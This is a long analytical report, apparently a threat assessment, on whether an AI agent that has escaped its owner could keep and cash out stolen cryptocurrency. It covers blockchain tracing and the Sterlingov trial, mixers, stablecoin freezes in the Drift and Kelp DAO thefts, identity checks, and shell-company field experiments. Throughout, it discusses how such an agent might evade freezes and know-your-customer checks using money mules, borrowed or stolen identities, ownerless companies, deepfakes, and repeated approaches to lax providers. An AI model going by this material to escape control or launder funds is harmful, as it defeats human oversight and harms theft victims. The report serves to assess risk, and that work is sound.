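Courts have examined the same software with less data. In 2024, a jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of money laundering offences for running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that handled roughly $336 million in bitcoin. His lawyers asked the judge to exclude the Chainalysis evidence under the Daubert test, which American judges use to keep unreliable expert testimony from a jury. One factor in the test is the method's known or potential error rate, which Chainalysis had not recorded.

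The judge admitted the evidence anyway. According to Schwinger, one government expert testified that she knew of no false positives, and the defence's expert called co-spending "highly reliable" but said the fingerprint method was prone to error. FBI agents had also sent test payments through the mixer and manually attributed five addresses to it, of which Reactor had identified four.

That test is weak evidence of Reactor's accuracy. With only five addresses, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of the mixer's addresses that Reactor would find runs from about 28% to 99%. The test also can't measure false positives, because all five addresses belonged to the mixer. *Ghost Clusters* supports the judge's conclusion better than the evidence in the case did.

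It was harder to link Sterlingov to Bitcoin Fog than to link bitcoin addresses to it. The Department of Justice said the trial had shown that police can identify an address's owner by analysing the blockchain, but the prosecution also needed much other evidence. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) lists forum posts, IP addresses and material found in Sterlingov's possession.

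L33tz and Baydakova describe the disputed links in *Sterlingov Appeal*. An account in Sterlingov's name at Mt. Gox, an early exchange, sent 36 bitcoin to an outside wallet, which the government's chart drew as a piggy bank with a question mark. The government then followed the money through several more steps to the mixer Bitcoin Fog. It also showed that someone had logged in to Sterlingov's account at a payment service and to accounts that had dealt with the mixer from the same internet address, about a minute apart. Defence experts replied that the address probably belonged to a privacy service with many users.

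At the appeal hearing in May 2026, one judge objected that the government called the match "likely" without showing how often it would happen by chance. The Rage's *US Recommends 30-Year Prison Sentence For Alleged Bitcoin Fog Operator* reports that J.W. Verret, a forensic accountant who testified for the defence, had earlier found "no financial forensic evidence" that Sterlingov ran the mixer. Keely's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (2026) reports that the appeal court nevertheless upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable. The court accepted that a jury could hear the evidence, but it didn't provide the missing error rate.

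An AI agent might never have opened an account in anybody's name. Investigators would then have nothing like the Mt. Gox account to work back to, so they could locate the agent's money exactly and still not know who, if anyone, was behind it.

### Mixers and privacy coins

After coins pass through a mixer, an investigator has a list of possible trails instead of a definite one. If 100 people each deposit one coin and later withdraw one to a new address, a given withdrawal could belong to any of them. The investigator can still see that the money passed through a mixer, and an exchange may refuse it for that reason alone. In *Unmixing the Mix*, Tippe and Deckers (2025) put the fees of centralised mixers at 0.5% to 5% per transaction, or $500 to $5,000 on $100,000. They accept that the usual tracing rules have limits when users mix their coins properly.

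Mixer users often leave clues to which deposit funded a withdrawal. Investigators can narrow the candidates if a withdrawal closely matches an earlier deposit in amount and timing, or if the withdrawn coins are later combined with coins already tied to the same person. DSHR's Blog (2024) argues that keeping the identity behind an address hidden takes unrealistically intense attention to security. That level of care may not be unrealistic for software.

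A mixer's operator can also expose its users. Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues note in *Mixed Signals* that centralised mixers collect identifying information about their users, and BestMixer's records ended up with the police. Wu and Bear (2026) find in *Crypto privacy after sanctions* that sanctions in 2022 fragmented the market and that privacy services designed to comply with the law now dominate it. If those services keep stolen coins out, thieves will have fewer other users' transactions to hide among.

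Privacy coins hide payment details on the ledger itself. Monero conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount by default, so a trace normally stops where someone buys it and can resume only if investigators find a matching sale. Zcash makes concealment optional, and investigators can compare any amounts left visible when coins enter and leave its hidden part.

### Acting on a trace

A trace must be early as well as correct to stop stolen funds from being cashed out. Chainalysis initially estimated that illicit cryptocurrency transactions totaled $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* raised that figure to $46.1 billion because the company had identified more addresses. Nearly half of the revised total was therefore missing from the first estimate, and an exchange that relied on the early labels could have accepted many of the deposits without warning. The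 later labels may help prosecutors, but they can't reverse a bank transfer that has already been made.

Even a perfect trace only shows where the money is. An investigator can watch stolen ether in a self-custody wallet for years, but has to wait until it reaches a company that can block it. If the thief still holds USDT, a request to Tether may be enough to get it frozen.

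## Freezing stablecoins before the thief sells them

Freezing USDT or USDC only helps if the issuer blocks the right address before the thief sells, and the issuer may take hours to act or decide not to.

### How a freeze works

The program that runs USDT on Ethereum keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any USDT transfer from them. BlockSec describes three functions that only Tether can use: `addBlackList` puts an address on the list, `removeBlackList` takes it off, and `destroyBlackFunds` erases a blocked address's balance and reduces the total supply of USDT by the same amount. The same functions exist on Tron, a blockchain that carries more than half of all USDT.

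In the Ethereum code that Qin and colleagues reproduce, the check covers only the sender, so a blocked address can still receive USDT but cannot send it on. Circle's program for USDC also checks the recipient, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, so payments to a blocked address fail. Each block applies to only one token, so the holder can still move any ether at the same address.

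A freeze doesn't return the money to its owner. To return it, Tether destroys the frozen tokens and creates new ones at an address controlled by the authorities or the victim. Tether usually needs a court order for this, but not for the freeze itself. Circle has no such process, so frozen USDC stays where it is until Circle lifts the block.

Most Tether freezes begin with a request from the police or another public agency. BlockSec reports that Tether works with more than 275 agencies in 59 jurisdictions and handled over 900 requests in three years, about 460 of them from the United States. A verified request that cites legal grounds is enough for a freeze, and in urgent cases Tether has acted on an informal email and received the paperwork later. It also blocks addresses on the US sanctions list without waiting for a request, and it acts on leads from a financial crime unit it set up with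 the Tron network and the tracing company TRM Labs.

Several Tether officials have to approve each freeze. One submits it on the ledger and another confirms it, and the address stays usable until the confirmation. The submission is public, so the holder can see it and move the money before the freeze takes effect. BlockSec puts the gap at up to 44 minutes on Tron. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 116 cases on Ethereum in which a substantial sum left during the gap, $73.7 million in all. The median gap in these cases was 5.3 hours, which probably overstates the usual delay, because a longer gap gives the holder more chance to move money and so be counted.

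AMLBot had earlier estimated the losses from this delay at about $78 million since 2017. Tether confirmed the delay and defended it as a tradeoff for preventing any one person from freezing funds alone. Circle blocks an address in a single transaction, which avoids the delay.

A freeze is an ordinary transaction, so even a confirmed one has to wait for the network to process it. The operators who assemble transactions generally favour those with higher fees. Wu and colleagues found eight Tether freezes between October 2021 and February 2024 that failed because Tether had not allowed enough for processing. Another freeze waited more than three hours because its fee was too low, and the holder moved 100,000 USDT in the meantime.

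The signatures and fees may be the smaller part of the delay. Before Tether acts, the victim has to notice the theft, an investigator has to trace the tokens, and usually an agency has to write to Tether. Outsiders cannot see how long these steps take, but an AI agent with a prepared exploit could sell the tokens well before they are finished.

### What the law requires

Tether's terms of service allow it to freeze tokens when the law requires it, or when Tether "in its sole discretion" thinks it prudent. Under its narrower policy, Circle blocks an address to protect its network, for instance if someone has stolen the keys that create new USDC, or to comply with a law, a regulation or a court order.

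According to Wu and colleagues, the US GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires licensed issuers to keep the technical means to freeze or destroy tokens and to comply with lawful blocking orders. BlockSec adds that foreign issuers such as Tether must register with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and show that they can obey such orders, with a transition period until mid-2028.

The Act's implementing rules on money laundering and sanctions, the ones most relevant to freezes, are still proposals. The statutory duty to obey blocking orders also does not require an issuer to act on a victim's plea or an investigator's warning, which may be all the issuer has in the first hours after a theft.

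Sanctions law gives issuers a stronger reason to freeze funds quickly when the holder is sanctioned. Wu and colleagues note that the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an issuer that let a $10 million transfer through could owe $20 million. They model the freeze as a contest in which the issuer and the holder both pay for faster processing. In the model, heavier penalties make freezes succeed more often, but at a growing cost to the issuer.

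### How much the issuers have frozen

Each freeze leaves a record on the public ledger, so anyone can check the counts. This is useful because most published figures come from companies that sell screening or investigation services.

| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses, 2023–2025 (AMLBot) | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen, 2023–2025 (AMLBot) | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
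| Usual trigger | A verified request, the sanctions list or Tether's own judgement | A court order or other legal duty |
| Can destroy and reissue frozen tokens | Yes | No such process |
| Addresses already empty when blocked, on Ethereum (Wu and colleagues) | 7.3% | 18.7% |

AMLBot's totals, from a snapshot of 7 October 2025, show that Tether had frozen about 30 times as much value as Circle, at about 20 times as many addresses. (AMLBot's summary gives 30 for both, but its own counts don't support that for addresses.) Part of the difference is due to USDT's larger supply. On Ethereum alone, AMLBot found $1.54 billion of frozen USDT and $109 million of frozen USDC, a ratio of 14 to 1, while Wu and colleagues put the supply there at about $99 billion of USDT and $48 billion of USDC. Relative to supply, Tether had frozen roughly seven times as much. AMLBot's earlier research also found more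 illicit use of USDT than of USDC, so this ratio doesn't cleanly measure how willing each company is to act.

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Court papers from the Binance theft of October 2026 list about $824.8 million in Circle-linked wallets as frozen, according to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*.

In 2025, Tether put its own total at more than $2.7 billion "frozen or reissued", according to AMLBot. That figure is not directly comparable with AMLBot's count. Tether has frozen more since then, including $182 million at five Tron addresses in one action in January 2026.

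BlockSec counted 4,163 newly blocked USDT addresses in 2025, holding $1.26 billion. Tether destroyed $698 million in frozen tokens that year. Tokens often sit frozen for months before Tether destroys them, so some of the $698 million must date from earlier freezes, and the two totals can't show what share of the money frozen in 2025 reached victims or the state. Tether lifted the block on 150 of the 4,163 addresses, or 3.6%, before the year ended.

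The number of frozen addresses is a poor guide to how much money freezes stop. Of these addresses, 275 held 75% of the frozen value, and 1,404 held nothing. In July 2025 Tether blocked 1,158 addresses, nearly three times as many as in any other month, but it froze less value than in April, when it blocked 286.

### How much leaves before the freeze

Wu and colleagues examined every freeze of USDT and USDC addresses on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025, starting with 2,418 USDT addresses and 341 USDC addresses. They excluded freezes that the issuer later lifted, freezes that Tether used to rescue tokens sent to the wrong place, shared services such as exchanges, and addresses that had never held the token. The remaining 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses held $1.41 billion in USDT and $108 million in USDC when the freezes took effect.

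At 146 of the USDT addresses (7.3%) and 23 of the USDC addresses (18.7%), nothing was left to freeze. Another 250 USDT addresses and 7 USDC addresses held less than $1,000, so about a fifth of the USDT freezes and a quarter of the USDC freezes caught less than that amount. BlockSec's figure for empty addresses in 2025 is much higher, at 33.7%, but it mostly covers Tron and doesn't exclude addresses that never held any USDT.

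According to the paper, holders sometimes pay to have a transfer processed ahead of a freeze, but such last-minute races are rare, and most of the money leaves days or weeks earlier.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more money faster freezes could catch. About $207 million left these addresses in substantial transfers in the last 26.5 hours before the freezes, so if every freeze had come about a day sooner, the issuers could have caught at most about 14% more than they did. Another $1.63 billion or so left between 88 days and 26.5 hours before the freezes. The issuers therefore froze about 45% of the money that was either still there or had left in the previous 88 days.

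That 45% could be too high or too low. Some of the transfers were probably ordinary payments by people who expected no freeze, and some of the money may have moved to another address in the sample and been frozen there. But the sample contains only addresses that an issuer eventually blocked, so it leaves out any thief who sold everything without being blocked. The share of all stolen stablecoins that issuers freeze must therefore be lower than this sample suggests.

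Money that escapes a freeze can still be subject to an identity check at a regulated exchange. Wu and colleagues traced $4.05 billion out of these addresses but could not classify the destination of 88% of it. Regulated exchanges received $309 million, more than any other type of service they could identify.

### The Drift theft

On 1 April 2026, thieves stole about $280 million in twelve minutes from Drift, a decentralised exchange on the Solana blockchain (other estimates run to $295 million). Investigators have attributed the theft to North Korea. The most detailed timeline comes from a lawsuit against Circle, McCollum's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which presents one side's allegations.

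The theft began at about 11:15 a.m. New York time. The thieves swapped the stolen assets for USDC and then used Circle's bridge to move it to Ethereum. This bridge destroys USDC on one blockchain and issues it on the other, so the money remained under Circle's control throughout. At 12:15 p.m. a prominent investor publicly asked for someone at Circle to get in touch. Half an hour later, a company that makes bridge software switched off its Solana connection. Drift announced at 2:58 p.m. that it was under attack and had suspended withdrawals. The transfers through Circle's bridge continued for about eight hours, by McCollum's account, and Circle froze nothing. The thieves sold the USDC for ether once it was on Ethereum.

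ZachXBT, a well-known independent investigator, said Circle had six hours to act and that over $230 million crossed, as quoted in The Block's *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction*. DL News (2026) reports that smaller companies froze some of the stolen funds, which is why the thieves kept about $230 million rather than the full amount. Neither account breaks the transfers down by hour, so we can't tell from them how much a freeze partway through would have saved.

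Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that the company freezes USDC only when law enforcement or the courts direct it to, and he warned against acting outside established legal processes in private matters. James Seyffart, a Bloomberg analyst, called this a weak excuse. ForkLog's *Drift Protocol investors file class action lawsuit against Circle* (2026) quotes his view that a project has a defence if it cannot freeze funds, but that a company able to freeze them should do so after a hack.

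Allaire's argument is reasonable in general, because if Circle froze money whenever enough people on social media called it stolen, it would end up judging disputes, including cases where a trader says the code allowed what they did. The argument is weaker in the Drift case, where the victim had announced the attack publicly and, McCollum alleges, contacted Circle directly.

McCollum, who says he had about $23,500 on Drift, filed the suit on 14 April on behalf of everyone who lost money. He accuses Circle of aiding the theft or, failing that, of negligence. His evidence that Circle could have acted includes a freeze nine days earlier, when it blocked 16 wallets in connection with a sealed civil case. Nobody disputes that Circle had the ability, but a freeze tied to a court case is also consistent with Allaire's policy. McCollum also quotes a clause under which Circle may suspend accounts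 at its "sole and absolute discretion". The clause comes from Circle's agreement with customers who buy new USDC from it, and may not cover wallets belonging to anyone else.

The Drift theft was close to an ideal case for an issuer freeze. It was large and public, and the thieves chose to put the money into a freezable token and leave it there for hours. How much stolen money an AI agent would keep may therefore depend as much on the issuer's policy on when to act as on how fast it can act.

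### Kelp DAO and freezes without an issuer

Ether has no issuer, so a thief who has sold stablecoins for it is usually safe from a freeze. The Kelp DAO theft showed that this safety depends on which blockchain the ether is on.

Kelp DAO's rsETH token represents ether that its owners have locked up to help run Ethereum. On 18 April 2026 attackers tricked the token's bridge into releasing 116,500 unbacked rsETH, nominally worth $292 million. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) explains that the attackers used these tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in a tokenised form of ether. They then left 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum.

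Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve people, any nine of whom can replace the network's core programs. Late on 20 April, New York time, the council replaced the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, moved the thieves' ether, and restored the original program, all in one Ethereum transaction. (Arbitrum's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on the 21st, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already appeared by then.) The temporary program could issue a transaction in the name of another address without that address's secret key. The council used it to send the ether to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's governing body can unlock.

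The council froze about a quarter of the nominal value of the theft, more than two days after it happened. It could still do so because the thieves had left the ether on Arbitrum while the council's members argued about whether to act. One member described "countless hours of debates" and said that law enforcement had given input.

A legal claim delayed the return of the ether to the victims. On 1 May a law firm served a restraining notice on behalf of people who hold unpaid court judgments against North Korea and Iran over terrorism. It argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, it was now North Korean property and the firm's clients could claim it. Aave LLC, which contributes to one of the lending programs the thieves had used, filed an emergency motion to lift the notice, yyctrader reports in *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*.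 The court let Arbitrum's members vote on moving the ether to Aave but left open whether the creditors could eventually take it, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

Travers Smith gives two older examples of people moving coins without the holder's key. In 2016, after a thief drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum network agreed to rewrite the ledger and take the coins back. A minority kept the old ledger going as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. In 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a decentralised finance application, to use a known flaw in the application's code to retrieve assets from a $320 million theft.

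In each case, someone had enough control over the program or the network to override the key. Arbitrum's council had that control by design. The main Ethereum network has no such council, and a repeat of 2016 would need far more people to agree. An agent or thief holding ether there therefore faces much less risk of losing it this way.

### Freezes of the wrong money

Tether freezes tokens without giving holders notice or a chance to appeal first. In April 2025 it froze about $44.7 million at the request of the Bulgarian police. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued, claiming that Tether had ignored the formal procedure for foreign requests and that the freeze had prevented legitimate investments. Issuers will have a reason to wait for more paperwork if Riverstone wins, and to freeze before it arrives if McCollum wins.

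It is unknown how often issuers freeze innocent people's money. The 3.6% of addresses that Tether unblocked within 2025 is not an error rate, because some blocks were presumably temporary holds that were no longer needed, and some owners may have failed to get a mistake corrected. Addresses blocked late in the year also had little time to be unblocked. Wu and colleagues dropped 102 of the 341 blocked USDC addresses when filtering out lifted blocks, which suggests that Circle reversed about 30% of its blocks over the whole period. They attribute reversals to tests and corrected compliance problems as well as to mistakes. Still, the figure makes it hard to assume that waiting for legal orders leads to few reversals.

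The same data lends some support to the objection that these powers are arbitrary. Of the 2,113 addresses in Wu and colleagues' final sample, 41 were on the US sanctions list, 139 appeared in public court records, and another 461 behaved like phishing accounts. The public can find no stated reason for the remaining 70% or so. Sealed cases and confidential police requests may well explain most of them, but outsiders can't check.

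Most of the Arbitrum users who commented on the council's notice approved of the Kelp decision, but several raised a similar complaint, that there are no published criteria for when the council may take someone's coins or who may ask it to. Travers Smith adds that if investigators mistakenly trace stolen funds to an innocent person's address, that person could have a claim against whoever received the coins and perhaps against the council.

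The main argument for freezing quickly is that wrongly freezing tokens is easier to undo than failing to freeze stolen ones. Among the 2025 blocks that Tether lifted, the median lasted 18 days, and the owners still had their tokens. If a thief swaps stolen tokens for ether at another address, the victim may never recover the money. This argument supports a temporary hold, but it is much weaker for a block that lasts for years or ends with Tether destroying the tokens. Keeping holds short, and letting them lapse unless a court or police force confirms them, would address much of the criticism of both Circle and Tether, though a mistaken hold would still disrupt an honest business.

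An AI agent with honestly earned USDT would struggle to contest a mistaken freeze. Riverstone could hire lawyers and sue in its own name, but an agent acting for nobody has no legal standing. It would need a person or company to claim the tokens for it, and that claimant would have to explain where the money came from.

### Why shared pools are hard to freeze

An issuer can block any address, including that of a program that holds many people's tokens, but blocking such a program rarely makes sense. Suppose a pool holds 60 million USDT and 40 million of another stablecoin, and a thief deposited 1 million of the USDT. The thief's tokens are mixed with everyone else's, and the thief now owns a claim on 1% of everything in the pool. To freeze that million, Tether would have to block the pool's address, which would lock up all 60 million USDT, including 59 million that came from other people.

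Depositors could no longer withdraw USDT, so they would all try to withdraw the other stablecoin, and the pool would have 40 million to meet claims of 100 million. Qin and colleagues compare this to a bank run. A bank might suspend withdrawals, but the pool's program would keep paying out at an ever worse exchange rate, and those who withdrew last would lose the most. The thief could also withdraw part of the money in the other stablecoin, which Tether doesn't control.

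Tether can do better by waiting for the thief's withdrawal. Investigators can watch the ledger for it and ask Tether to block the address that receives the payout. That works only if the payout is in USDT and the thief doesn't sell it immediately. If the pool pays out in ether on Ethereum, the next company that can stop the money is usually a centralised exchange.

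## Identity checks at exchanges and banks

A thief or an AI agent needs an account to sell ether for dollars at a centralised exchange, and somebody has to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check to open one.

### How a compliance officer runs the check

An applicant enters a name, date of birth and address, then photographs an identity document. Software reads the document and looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong typeface or check digits that don't match the number beside them. Most modern passports have a chip that holds the portrait and personal details, digitally signed by the issuing government. Even a forger who prints a convincing page can't produce that signature, so a check that reads the chip is much stronger than one that relies on a photograph.

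The applicant then looks into a camera and may be asked to turn their head. Software scores how likely it is that a live person is present and that the face matches the ID photo, and the company sets the minimum scores for passing. Raising these minimums keeps out more impostors but also turns away more honest customers with ten-year-old photos.

Next, the company compares the applicant's details with outside records, such as credit files, lists of stolen documents and sanctions lists. This works well against invented people, who have no history, but less well against stolen identities, whose details are real.

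Customers with modest sums often face no further checks when opening an account. If the sums are large or something looks odd, a compliance officer asks for evidence of where the money came from, such as payslips or a contract of sale. Monitoring continues as long as the account is open. Software compares deposits and withdrawals with what the customer said to expect, tracing programs score incoming coins for risk, and staff review the alerts.

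A company applying for an account has to supply its registration documents and name its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Many countries set the ownership threshold at 25%. If Company B owns 60% of the applicant, Company A, and Maria owns half of Company B, then Maria indirectly owns 30% of Company A. She has to pass the check even though she isn't on Company A's list of shareholders.

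If the identity checks work, the exchange knows that a real person with genuine documents opened the account, but not whether that person will control it afterwards. Only later monitoring and questions about the source of funds have much chance of revealing that someone else controls the account.

### The travel rule

An exchange checks the identity of its own customer, but not of the person at the other end of a payment. The travel rule is meant to fill that gap. FATF (2026) describes it as a duty to obtain, hold and transmit specified information about the sender and the recipient, immediately and securely, when a payment passes between regulated firms. Banks already do this for wire transfers. With cryptocurrency, exchanges generally send the names through a separate messaging system, because an ordinary blockchain payment doesn't include them. The receiving exchange can then screen the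 sender and check that the intended recipient is its customer.

Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered FATF's 2026 survey question on the rule, 91 (83%) had passed a law to implement it, up from 73% a year earlier. Another 11 were in the process of doing so. But 55 of the 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under the rule. FATF's summary calls this "almost half", but it is 60%. Only 36 of the 109, or a third, had both passed a law and taken such action.

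These answers are self-reported and unverified. FATF's formal assessments are less encouraging. Of 149 jurisdictions assessed by April 2026, 43 (29%) met or mostly met the criterion that includes the travel rule. That criterion also covers other preventive measures, and the assessments may not reflect recent laws, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the self-reported one.

The rule works only if both exchanges follow it. For two jurisdictions picked at random from the 109, there is about a 70% chance that both have a law and about an 11% chance that both have also acted on it. The share of trading by value that is covered may be higher, since a few large exchanges handle much of the trading.

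Even if the rule were fully adopted, coins that an agent sends from a self-custody wallet would arrive without customer data, because no company sends them. The receiving exchange has to rely on tracing and on what its own customer tells it. The rule is more useful when money moves from a lax exchange to a strict one, because the strict exchange should receive a name that it can question.

FATF reports that certain offshore exchanges deliberately ask for less identification than their licensed rivals and use the savings to offer better prices. Some advise customers to give false information. Others run nested accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary retail customers. Of 114 jurisdictions that responded on licensing, 39 require both domestic exchanges and certain foreign ones to be licensed.

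### An applicant without a legal identity

Anti-money-laundering rules recognise people and legal persons, such as companies, as customers. An AI agent is neither, so an honest application in its own name would fail the identity check. To open an account, the agent has to use the identity of a person or company, which it can get by consent, deceit or forgery.

Agents doing legitimate work ordinarily use the account of a person or company that has agreed to it. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a service that lets an agent pay with a card issued to a person or company. The cardholder has already passed the bank's identity check and still holds the account. This suits a business that wants software to buy things for it, but it is much less useful to an agent that has escaped its owner, because the owner can cancel the card.

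An escaped agent could instead pay somebody to lend it an identity. Investigators call a person who does this for criminals a money mule. The mule has a real face and documents, which are the main things the agent lacks, but also has legal control of the account and can keep the money. Like a human gang, an agent could threaten a mule who steals from it, but it would find the threat harder to carry out.

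Deceit includes using a stolen identity or persuading someone to open an account for a false purpose. An agent using a stolen identity still has to pass the face check. Forging an identity is harder because the invented person has to pass the document, face and database checks at the same time.

Using a company doesn't get an AI agent past identity checks if the compliance officer insists on finding the beneficial owner. That search should end with a human being, and an agent that owns the company through a chain of other companies has none to present. A company therefore helps the agent mainly when the people who sell companies, or the banks that serve them, don't enforce the requirement to identify a human owner.

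Human thieves have some of these difficulties too, since few want to cash out under their own names. But a human can always use genuine documents and appear in person, at the risk of arrest, while an AI agent cannot. If the agent hires a mule, though, the mule bears most of the risk of prison.

### What tests of agents show

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks for financial services among these skills, alongside buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models had particular trouble with identity verification in the original tests.

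In later results, AISI tracked models on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

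These results don't show that models can now pass identity checks. AISI reports no separate score for those checks, and a model could exceed 60% across the 11 tasks while failing every identity check among them. A model can also obtain money without passing a check. AISI used simplified versions of the real tasks and judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. A real exchange might also block an applicant after one bad forgery, while a benchmark usually allows repeated attempts.

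The most direct evidence available is the finding that models struggled with identity verification. That finding is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about the models of October 2026.

Testing an agent on its own may also miss the easiest way to pass an identity check. An agent with money could hire a person to appear on camera. Its success would then depend on how well it recruits and supervises that person, which a model could do well even if it is bad at forging a face.

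### Buying a company without showing a passport

The best measurements of how often identity checks fail for humans come from researchers who posed as customers. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports two rounds of an experiment on corporate service providers, the firms that set up and sell companies. The researchers asked these firms for shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts.

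In 2010–11 researchers emailed 7,146 requests to almost 3,800 providers in more than 170 jurisdictions, posing as 21 consultants who wanted to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked how much a company would cost and which identity documents the buyer would have to supply. The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020–21 with about 5,400 requests to a different and larger pool of providers.

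| Outcome of the request | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified copy of photo identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identity document required | 8.7% | 10% |

The failure rate of about 9% looks low largely because most of the other requests went unanswered. Of the providers that replied in the first round, 22% asked for no identity document. Excluding those that refused to do business, the share works out to about 30% in the first round and about 40% in the second.

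Sending another email takes an agent almost no effort, so the failure rate per email matters less than whether anyone agrees. Findley and colleagues calculate that a customer needed an average of 11 approaches in the first round, and 10 in the second, to get an offer that didn't require identification. If each approach had an independent 9% chance of success, 50 approaches would have a 99% chance of producing at least one such offer.

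In the first round, providers in offshore financial centres were the strictest. A buyer had to approach more than 25 of them to find one that asked for no document, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. Providers in the United States ignored 78% of the requests, but 274 of the 660 replies offered a company without identification. An agent with stolen money could afford to offer a premium, which made providers less likely to follow the rules, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014).

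The experiment may overstate how easy it is to complete a purchase, because the researchers classified providers by their emails, and some might still have asked for a passport before handing over the company. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the small rise from 8.7% to 10% doesn't establish that checks got worse, but it does make it hard to argue that a decade of new rules improved them much.

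The main reform of that decade was the public register of beneficial owners, on which companies have to declare who controls them. Findley and colleagues point out that companies didn't have to prove what they declared. One entry in the British register named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025, so the results may be out of date there.

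### Asking banks for an account

A shell company still needs an account, and banks are under much closer supervision than company sellers. The same group of political scientists therefore ran a separate experiment on banks, described in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2021). They legally set up 12 companies in places chosen to signal different risks. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, Pakistan suggested terrorist financing, and Australia and New Zealand were neutral comparisons. The researchers then requested corporate accounts from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms.

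Under FATF's standards, banks should examine risky customers more closely than safe ones. But in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found that a company's riskiness made little or no difference to how often banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. The company's stated turnover, which the researchers varied from $500,000 to $30 million, made no clear difference either. The main exception was signs of terrorist financing, which ICIJ reports made banks less likely to reply and more likely to refuse.

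A bank's failure to reply is hard to interpret. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that about 75% of banks didn't answer a neutral enquiry sent to every bank before the experiment. Most of the silence in the experiment therefore probably had nothing to do with suspicion.

The evidence is less clear on how often a bank would have opened an account without any identification. The 2022 conference paper combines the bank requests with the second round of company requests, and it reports the share of replies that required no document as 4% in the text but 7.3% in a table. Without the company requests, the rate for banks is roughly 2% to 6%. Banks therefore look stricter than company sellers, though the paper is preliminary and the inconsistency makes any exact figure unreliable.

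A bank that demands a passport from every customer treats risky and safe companies alike, but it would still stop an agent that has no passport. Findley and colleagues suggest that bank staff follow fixed routines instead of judging each case. If so, an agent with complete documents might attract little extra attention even if its business looked strange, but few staff would make an exception for an agent missing one standard document.

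According to ICIJ, about a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers for any representative might have been enough. This would help an AI agent, because its company could employ a real person with a passport and still have no human owner.

### Borrowed identities and synthetic faces

North Korea has for years placed remote IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. In July 2025 a US federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one such scheme. According to the Department of Justice, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get workers hired at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company.

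These workers had to satisfy employers, whose checks are often weaker than a bank's, so the case doesn't directly measure KYC failures. They also had human faces for video interviews and an accomplice with an American address. An agent could try to recruit an accomplice too, but one who knew about Chapman's sentence would demand high pay. The prosecutions cover only schemes that investigators discovered, so they don't show what share of false applicants got through.

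Synthetic video could reduce an AI agent's need for a human to appear on camera during identity checks. FATF describes recent recruitment scams in which attackers used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to win victims' trust. They then persuaded the victims to install malware or grant access to their wallets, and stole more than $1 million, mostly in stablecoins. These cases show that a synthetic face can convince people in conversation, but they provide little evidence about whether it can defeat software designed to detect it, since the victims were not running identity checks.

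FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes in attempts to get around identity checks. These reports are a poor basis for estimating how often the checks fail, because they include only the attempts that banks noticed. A rise in reports could mean that deepfakes succeed more often, that more people are trying them, or that banks have got better at catching them.

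### Illicit money in verified accounts

A great deal of criminal money reaches customer accounts at large exchanges despite their identity checks. *The Coin Laundry*, a 2025 investigation by ICIJ and 37 media partners, traced USDT from Huione Group, a Cambodian financial firm that laundered money for scam gangs. At least $408 million reached customer accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025, and at least $226 million reached accounts at OKX between February and July 2025.

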